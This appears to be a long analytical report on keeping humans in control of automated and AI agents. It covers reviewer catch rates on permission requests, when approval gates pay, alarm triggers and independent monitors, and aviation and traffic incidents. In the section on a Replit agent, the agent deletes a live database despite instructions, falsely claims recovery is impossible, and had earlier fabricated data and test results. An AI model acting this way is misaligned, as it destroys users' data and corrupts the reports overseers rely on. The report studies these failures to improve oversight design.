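Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested automation bias under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half the images, the experts had a 10-second countdown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

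In 38 of the 560 AI-aided judgments, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened equally often with and without the countdown. But the average error in these cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. The 7 percent understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 judgments include all those in which the AI was right. On average, the AI still made the experts more accurate.

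Automation bias varies with the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public. The safety report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when correcting them took extra work.

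### A missile battery and a trading desk

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot uses fixed rules to classify objects by features such as speed and flight path. On March 23, a battery classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no data link to their headquarters, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. On April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

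The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 4,000, about half of its missile warnings would have been false.

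At Citigroup, fixed-rule software was checking a person, but the confirmation step failed in a similar way. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered the figure in the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. According to UK regulators, automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader also saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading them. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and criticized the lack of a control that would have rejected the whole order. A single line giving the order's total value would probably have been harder to miss.

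### Approval rates and catch rates

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless or that they are safe. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 300 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 300 has an approval rate of 97 percent. A user who refuses 300 requests at random has the same rate but stops only about nine of the bad ones. If none of the requests were bad, the same rate would mean 300 mistaken refusals. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which requests were bad.

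Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check by a separate AI model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People stopped only six commands that the check let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

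The testers had no projects at risk, and Anthropic published the result while making the automated check its default. The check also did worse on harder cases in an earlier Anthropic evaluation, missing 17 percent of 52 actions from real sessions that went beyond what the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Reviewers have done better in other experiments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or refuse 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants approved 94 percent of the necessary actions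 and refused most of the unwanted ones, but they were less likely to refuse an action that looked harmless. While 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was traveling, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
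| Hossain and colleagues, redesigned prompt | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |

The rarity of bad requests may explain part of the gap. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. Bad requests from a working agent are probably much rarer than one in two, so the higher catch rates in the table are likely too optimistic for everyday use.

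### When an approval gate pays

Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *F* the cost of a bad action and *C* the average wait cost per request. A gate that stops a share *d* of the bad requests pays when

*bdF* > *C*, or equivalently *d* > *C* / (*bF*).

Suppose one request in 200 is bad, and waiting for an answer costs $20 on a quiet day and $1,000 during an attack. These figures are invented, but the costs of a mistake come from Section 2.

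| Request | Cost of a mistake | Expected harm per request without a gate | Wait cost | Catch rate above which the gate pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a server, quiet day | $50,000 | $250 | $20 | 8% |
| Isolate a server, during an attack | $50,000 | $250 | $1,000 | None |
| Wipe a server, during an attack | $2 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% |

During an attack, requiring human approval for isolation would not be justified even with a perfect reviewer, because the delay does more harm than all the mistakes combined. The other two approval gates would be justified if reviewers had a catch rate of 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, but not at 5 percent, the testers' rate after 50 requests.

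A gate also becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. If only one request in 2,000 were bad, a gate on isolation during quiet days would be justified only if reviewers caught more than 80 percent of the bad requests, and a gate on wiping would at best break even.

The formula leaves out good requests that people refuse. If they wrongly refuse a share *r* of these, at a cost of *G* each, the gate pays only when

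*bdF* > *C* + (1 − *b*)*rG*.

People using the redesigned prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested caught more bad requests than people using an ordinary one, but they approved only 86 percent of good requests instead of 92 percent. Based on the quiet-day figures above, the extra catches would be worth about $77 per request. Ignoring the extra reading time, the redesign would save money only if refusing a good request cost less than about $1,300. Refusing to isolate the file servers in Section 1 during a real attack would cost $950,000.

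### Reviewing everything, reviewing a sample, or interrupting

Reviewing every action can prevent any kind of mistake, but it tires people until they give up reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect. Because people may approve requests out of fatigue, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want.

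Reviewing a random sample reduces the work, but it reduces the gate's benefits and drawbacks by the same proportion. A gate that does more harm than good when people review every request will also do so with a sample, unless people catch a larger share of bad requests when they review fewer. If Anthropic's testers reviewed one request in three and kept their early catch rate of 17 percent, they would stop 5.7 percent of all bad requests. If they reviewed every request at their later rate of 5 percent, they would stop slightly fewer and do three times the work. Reviewing the sample after the agent has acted prevents nothing directly, but it causes no delay and takes little work to provide an estimate of *b*.

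Software could also filter what people review. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for a submarine, where a technician with other urgent duties also watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. The software would estimate the technician's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth, its recent maneuvers and the number of ships nearby. When workload is high, it would hold back low-value alerts. When outside communications are active and an intrusion is more likely, it would let more alerts through.

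For each alert, the technician might review nothing, check the riskiest step, read the AI's full reasoning or, if the submarine can communicate, pass the case to a team on shore. The software would also force occasional reviews to keep people in practice, and log everything it hid from them. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data predict how well people review. They call this a hypothesis and took no measurements.

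Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer watching the agent and interrupting it over approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Over roughly the same range of experience, users go from interrupting 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work, and argues against laws that would require people to approve every action.

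The data fit that interpretation but don't show that monitoring catches errors. The Decoder calls the rise in interruptions small. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users supplied missing context or corrected the agent in only 32 percent of interruptions, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Interrupting works best when harm builds up slowly. The Citigroup trader was able to stop the order after less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had been sold, because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. But an agent can delete a backup before anyone objects, and it may not stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox despite an instruction to confirm first, and continued after she told it to stop. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching and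 able to take over quickly (Section 7), so it would not have helped the sleeping analyst.

### Fewer and better gates

People who want to keep decisions with humans can reply that much of this evidence comes from badly designed approval steps. Claude Code's users approve nearly every individual command but reject 39 percent of its plans. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that the same people are willing to refuse when a request covers a whole piece of work.

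A better approval request can also give the reviewer information that an ordinary one lacks. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse. The redesigned prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and explains what went into the file.

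Most of the redesigned prompt's advantage over an ordinary one came from the information it added. People who saw the same facts as a plain log approved 33 percent of the bad requests, compared with 24 percent among those who saw the redesigned prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The median decision with the redesigned prompt took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for an ordinary prompt. That is fast enough for an incident that lasts ten minutes but too slow for the 27-second collapse of the Iberian grid.

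Field evidence suggests that security analysts disagree with an AI agent when they can check its work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that Banstola, Irving and colleagues built for a university's security team. The agent could look up data and draft reports but could not change anything. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts. They reused at least part of its text in 91 percent of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67 percent, and in 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended. The analysts often had knowledge the agent lacked. For example, they recognized a type of private connection as normal among students, while the agent was repeatedly unsure about it. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking the agent for its source.

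The analysts rarely used the agent until it attached screenshots of its sources, which let them verify a claim without repeating the search. But when the analysts and the agent disagreed, nobody independently checked who was right. Most of the analysts' corrections also made the agent's conclusions less alarming, so the study is weak evidence that they would catch an attack the agent missed. They typically closed an alert 11.5 minutes after loading it, far longer than a Patriot crew had.

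Reducing the number of gates is not enough. Yan had another 35 people set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but these participants blocked only 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent for people who reviewed everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A company might do better to remove gates where review cannot do enough good to justify the delay, such as the one on isolating a server during an attack, and ban the few actions it would never approve.

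### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would randomly assign working security analysts to one of four arrangements and have them all handle the same replayed incidents with a real AI agent. The first group would decide whether to approve each action, and the second would do so only for high-stakes actions, using a well-designed prompt. The third would watch and could interrupt the agent. In the fourth arrangement, an automated check would decide alone. Time limits would range from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and sessions would last a full shift so that fatigue could set in. Independent experts would decide beforehand which requests were bad. The researchers would then compare total harm across the arrangements, including harm from delays and wrongly refused requests.

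Bad requests would have to be as rare as they are in real use, which makes the experiment expensive. Each group would need to review about 120 bad requests to reliably distinguish a 15 percent catch rate from a 30 percent one. If one request in 200 is bad, that means 24,000 requests per group, or 120 shifts of 200 requests each, for every time budget compared separately. Experiments in which half the requests are bad need far fewer people, but their reviewers have good reason to be suspicious.

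If human reviewers of high-stakes actions reduced total harm more than the automated check did in the 30-minute incidents, companies would have good reason to keep requiring their approval whenever time allows. If the reviewers did worse, even with half an hour to read the evidence and a prompt designed to help them, the main reason to have people approve individual actions would be to keep someone responsible for them.

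## Whether machines can tell when to act and when to hand back

If people catch few of a machine's mistakes, it matters more that the machine acts at the right moment. An agent that isolates servers by itself, one that takes over after five minutes and one that halts all file changes all need a trigger, as does any system that hands a decision back to a person. A trigger can fail because its measurement is wrong, or because the measurement is correct but doesn't mean what the designers assumed.

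### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added MCAS, fixed-rule software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

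Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, the MCAS software moved the stabilizer to push the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain countered with the trim switches, which move the same stabilizer, and five seconds after he finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did this more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew's last few corrections were too small, and all 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157, after its left sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the right one.

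KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, explains why MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Each time the pilots used the trim switches, the software reset, read the same false angle, and started again. The pilots could have kept control by correcting fully every time or by switching off the stabilizer's motor. Short corrections were dangerous because each one allowed MCAS to push again before the crew had undone the last push.

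Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The actual response times come from KNKT and from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Case | Response |
|---|---|
| Boeing test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | Over 10 seconds, with a result the pilot found "catastrophic" |
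| Lion Air 610 captain, first push | Under 2 seconds to pull back on the controls, about 10 to use the trim switches |
| Lion Air 610 captain, second push | 8 seconds to use the trim switches |
| Crew of the same aircraft's previous flight | 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem |
| Lion Air 610 crew | Never identified the problem |

The captain's first reaction was as fast as Boeing had assumed, but understanding the problem took far longer, as it does for drivers who take over a car (Section 7). The false reading made this harder because it also set off a stall warning, which shook the control column, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without setting off any of these alarms. A bad input can therefore make the machine act when it shouldn't and also confuse the person who has to take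 over.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly also helped justify letting a single sensor trigger MCAS. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous," and KNKT notes that a hazardous rating would generally have required two sensors. In 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, another engineer wrote in 2016 that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, but it did not shut down on either flight.

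Boeing's revised MCAS software compares both sensors and cannot act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. After acting once, it also cannot act again until the problem has gone away completely, a US aviation official told Congress (reported in Air101, 2019). The comparison would have blocked MCAS on both flights. It also allows one broken sensor to disable MCAS, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The same design would be riskier for a system that people depend on to save them.

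### Why most alarms are false

False stall warnings on the 737 were already known but rare. Boeing counted 25 activations of the control-column shaker during or shortly after takeoff in 17 years and over 240 million flight hours, or about one every 10 million hours. Most came from faulty angle sensors. The shaker almost never gave a false alarm, but most of its alarms at that stage of flight were false because real stalls were even rarer.

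Section 3's worked example showed the same effect. For any detector of rare events, let *e* be the share of checks that take place during a real emergency, *s* the share of emergencies the detector recognizes, and *f* the share of safe situations that it mistakes for emergencies. Then

share of alarms that are real = *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

When real incidents are very rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the incident rate. Suppose security software checks 5,000 computers once a day, and intruders reach 10 of them in a year. The software recognizes 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of safe checks. Each year it raises about 10 real alarms and 1,825 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 185 is real. Catching every attack would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the software could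 raise only one false alarm in about 184,000 safe checks. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000 and concluded that a useful system might need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events.

A second, independent check helps much more than a slightly better detector. If the check confirms 95 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms, about 9 real alarms and 18 false ones remain, so a third are real. In Section 1, isolating the file servers was worthwhile when an attack was more than 5 percent likely. The agent could therefore isolate them, but only after the check confirms an alarm.

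The figures in Section 5 would justify blocking file changes for 23 minutes even after an unconfirmed alarm, which has about a 0.5 percent chance of being real. But the company would get five such alarms a day, and its staff would probably soon turn the blocking off.

### Security software that attacked healthy computers

After an update on April 21, 2010, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified a core Windows file as a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

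In January 2023, a faulty rule in an update to Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, flagged harmless shortcuts and deleted them, so people could no longer open programs from their usual menus. Microsoft advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked but doesn't act.

Fixed rules caused both incidents, and in both a central update changed the trigger on a very large number of computers at once. A company that tests its software for months with the actions switched off, as Section 3 suggested, can still have hundreds of false interventions soon after an update. It can limit the damage by trying each update on a few computers first and capping how many the software may isolate in an hour.

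Other false alarms come from correct measurements. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic reported in 2022 that security analysts considered most of their alarms false, but that many were what the researchers called benign triggers. In these cases, the software correctly detected behavior that had a legitimate explanation. The badly configured backup job in Section 1 is an example, because it does change hundreds of files. A second sensor that counts changed files would give the same result. Only information about why the files are changing, such as a record of the job, can prevent a false intervention, and an AI agent may be able to find that record.

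### How often AI agents stop to ask

An AI agent can start a transfer by asking a person what to do. Anthropic compared how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted in 7.1 percent, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. It asked less than half as often on the simplest tasks.

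These figures suggest that agents have some ability to recognize uncertainty, but most of the agent's stops had little to do with danger. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 percent. Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

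The study counted how often the agent stopped to ask, but in an incident it matters more how often the agent carried on when it should have stopped. An agent that asked at random in 16.4 percent of turns would have the same score. To tell the studied agent from a random one, researchers would have to check whether it was more likely to be wrong in the turns where it asked.

### Guessing on a factual quiz

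Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess. Its quiz, AA-Omniscience, launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalizes wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

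OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference, since only one model answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates can also change quickly. On an older version of the quiz, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent and its GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

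Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 59 percent of the other 400 wrongly and declines the rest, so 236 of its 836 answers, or 28 percent, are wrong. The second answers 4 percent of the other 400 wrongly, so 16 of its 616 answers, or under 3 percent, are wrong. An analyst has better reason to believe a definite diagnosis from the second model, at least for questions like those in the quiz.

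Incidents differ from a quiz in ways that matter for a trigger. Each quiz question has a settled answer, while the evidence in an incident is incomplete, changes by the minute and may be partly forged by an attacker. During an incident, an agent can also look for more evidence instead of answering from memory. Declining to answer carries no penalty in the quiz, but in an attack it adds to the harm done by waiting. Artificial Analysis itself notes that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software.

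A reluctance to guess could even be harmful. If the agent should isolate the servers whenever an attack is more than 5 percent likely, it should usually act while it still rates an attack as unlikely, and an agent that waits for certainty will act too late. The agent needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 5 in 100 of the alerts it rates at 5 percent turn out to be real attacks. A model could decline nearly every question it can't answer and still be badly calibrated about attacks. A company can test calibration by having the agent rate several hundred old alerts whose causes are now known.

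### The database that the agent said was lost

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. It then told him recovery was impossible, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function and it restored the data. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* notes that the agent had earlier fabricated data and test results.

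The agent had access to the live database, and only Lemkin's instructions were meant to stop it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones so that a similar mistake would no longer reach real data.

The false report about recovery could have done as much harm as the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand or overwritten what was left. When people take over from an agent, its summary is often the quickest thing to read, but it may reflect the agent's mistakes. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is also weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can give a plausible reason for an action that wasn't the actual cause.

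As with the errors in Section 4, one false statement can lead to others. In 2025, Anthropic had a model run a small shop for a month. The model invented a conversation, which led it to make further false claims before it recovered. An analyst who takes over should therefore check the most important facts at their source, starting with those that would change the next decision. If the agent reports that the backups are gone, the analyst should check the backup system before paying a ransom.

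### Four triggers compared

The table shows how four kinds of trigger might work on the file servers.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own confidence | The agent calls the analyst when it is unsure whether the backup job is to blame | Mistakes the agent is confident about, including those an attacker planted |
| An independent monitor | A separate program must also find signs of an attack | Errors that both share, such as a forged log that both read |
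| A fixed physical limit | The agent acts once 200 files have changed within a minute | Slow attacks, harmless causes and faulty measurements |
| Elapsed time | The agent takes over if nobody answers within five minutes | Everything about the incident except its length |

Confidence is the only one of the four that can draw on everything the agent has read, so it is the most useful for unfamiliar incidents. It is also the easiest to corrupt. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* cites some tests of earlier models in which reviewing their own reasoning did not make models more accurate, while outside feedback helped them repair code. In another test, planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps worse, except in versions that reasoned at length before answering.

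Barnes and colleagues found that none of the software-delivery agents they reviewed had built-in safety constraints that worked independently of their surroundings. The agents relied on outside approval steps and permissions for safety. Barnes and colleagues warn that this makes the outside controls an "unexamined single point of trust," which is the position the angle-of-attack sensor had on the 737 MAX.

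A monitor helps only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Suppose each makes a mistake in 1 percent of cases. Both will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but about once in 200 if half of each one's mistakes come from the same misleading log. A second AI model reading the same logs may therefore add less protection than a simple counter on the file system, which an intruder can't influence by writing text.

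Fixed limits are fast and easy to test, and they worked well for the collision avoidance system in Section 3. A limit can also depend on the type of action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agent actions on its public interface were irreversible, so an agent that always stopped before these would stop about once in 125 actions. Somebody still has to classify the actions correctly. Deleting a database, for example, is reversible only if the backup works.

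A timer works without a diagnosis of the problem, even when every other signal is confusing, but it can pass authority to an agent that has just made a serious mistake. MCAS combined a fixed limit with a timer. Its designers let it push again five seconds after a pilot stopped correcting it, even though the correction was evidence that the first push had been wrong.

Each trigger misses different things, so a company can combine them, but it should make stopping easier than starting. The agent might isolate a server only when both its own diagnosis and the independent counter indicate an attack. Any one of four signals could be enough to stop it from isolating more: low confidence, an objection from the monitor, a fifth isolated server or the end of a 30-minute period. Stopping too easily can hand a spreading attack to an analyst who isn't ready, so the agent should keep the servers it has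 already isolated disconnected while it calls the analyst.

The agent should also treat a person's correction as evidence. If the analyst reconnects a server, the agent should not isolate it again based on the same data. But an intruder could be posing as the analyst (Section 3), so before accepting the correction, the agent needs to confirm who made it, such as by calling the analyst's phone.

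## How transfers of authority have failed

A transfer of authority can fail even when it is triggered at the right moment. The autopilot of Air France Flight 447 correctly disconnected when it lost reliable airspeed data, but the pilots who took over stalled the aircraft within a minute. Investigators and companies have documented at least four other ways a transfer can fail. Most of the cases involve automation that follows fixed rules, though Waymo's driverless cars run on modern AI.

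### An abrupt handback on Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, at 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The official French report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), reconstructs what happened next.

At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The copilot in the right-hand seat said he had the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings, and then that they were climbing, and asked him several times to descend. At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on and sounded for 54 seconds, but the copilot flying kept pulling up, and neither copilot ever mentioned a stall. The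 aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The takeover required very little action. In the BEA's simulation, an aircraft with its controls left alone rolled slowly to one side but barely changed its pitch or altitude. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. Startle (Section 7) helps explain the pilot's first, excessive movement, but the investigators found it harder to explain why he kept pulling.

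The handback was also incomplete. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows pilots where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. At one point it indicated a climb, which the pilot may have followed. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Late in the fall, lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, therefore set off the warning, and pulling up silenced it.

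The pilots had not settled who was in charge. The captain had left without formally naming a deputy, though he had implied that it would be the copilot who was flying. That copilot had less than half the other's flying hours. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot began to lead, though neither said so. At 2:11:37 he took the controls, and the less experienced copilot took them back almost immediately without a word. Two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at once.

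The BEA also studied 13 similar events on other Airbus flights. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its limits. Most crews held their normal cruise attitude or descended, but the investigators found no sign that any crew had used the official procedure for unreliable airspeed. Airbus, the airline and the regulators had relied on that procedure to contain the risk, and because those flights had ended safely, they did not realize that crews weren't using it.

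Air France replaced the speed probes and added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and approaching stalls. Its captains must now name the relief pilot, who sits on the left and monitors while the other copilot flies. European regulators told crews not to re-engage the autopilot until the speed readings had been plausible for 30 seconds, which sets a condition for returning authority to the machine.

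An AI agent that stops work during a cyberattack could cause similar confusion if it kept recommending actions based on data it had found unreliable. An analyst who takes over safely quarantined servers may also do best to change nothing for the first few minutes.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes. His colleague was resting, so he was working with two screens and two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his direct phone lines to neighboring control centers. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

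Both aircraft carried TCAS, a fixed-rule system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. The two aircraft's units coordinate, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
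| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

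All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each crew had reason to think it was following the right authority. When a copilot in the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's crew gave priority to TCAS, as its designers intended. Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he turned to a third aircraft. He did not know that the Boeing was also descending, because its report overlapped with other radio calls.

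Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation. But the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time it hit the Boeing, so it would have passed below if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS order whatever a controller tells them before, during or after it, unless obeying the order would be too dangerous. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, later adopted this priority. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that the system is designed so that following such an order is the only procedure. The rule makes sense even if TCAS's decisions are no better than a controller's, because TCAS gives coordinated orders to both aircraft, and a controller who can't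 see those orders may contradict them.

The Boeing's crew acted as the new rule requires but still died, because the other crew did not follow the same procedure. A priority rule therefore has to cover everyone involved, including whoever loses authority. This is why the BFU also recommended a system that automatically sends TCAS orders to controllers. If a company's AI agent and on-call engineer can both move services between servers, they need a similar rule, and each must be able to see what the other is doing.

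### Too many requests at once in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights at major San Francisco intersections. At its height it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross on their own. But a car may first request confirmation from a person, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a remote team that answers these requests. In effect, the cars had authority to drive but sometimes stopped for human approval.

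The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Some stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Officials at a later city hearing reported that at least three cars had obstructed emergency services, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, who had trouble reaching someone to help move the cars.

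A team can have plenty of staff for an ordinary day and still be overwhelmed like this. In an invented example, 10 people each need 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. The fleet normally sends 10 a minute. If each car asks independently of the others, the number of requests in a minute follows a Poisson distribution and exceeds 20 only about once every 600 minutes. Under Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues, about 4 percent of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is a fifth of a second.

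Now suppose that a power cut makes 600 cars ask at the same moment.

time to clear the queue = requests × minutes per request ÷ staff = 600 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 30 minutes

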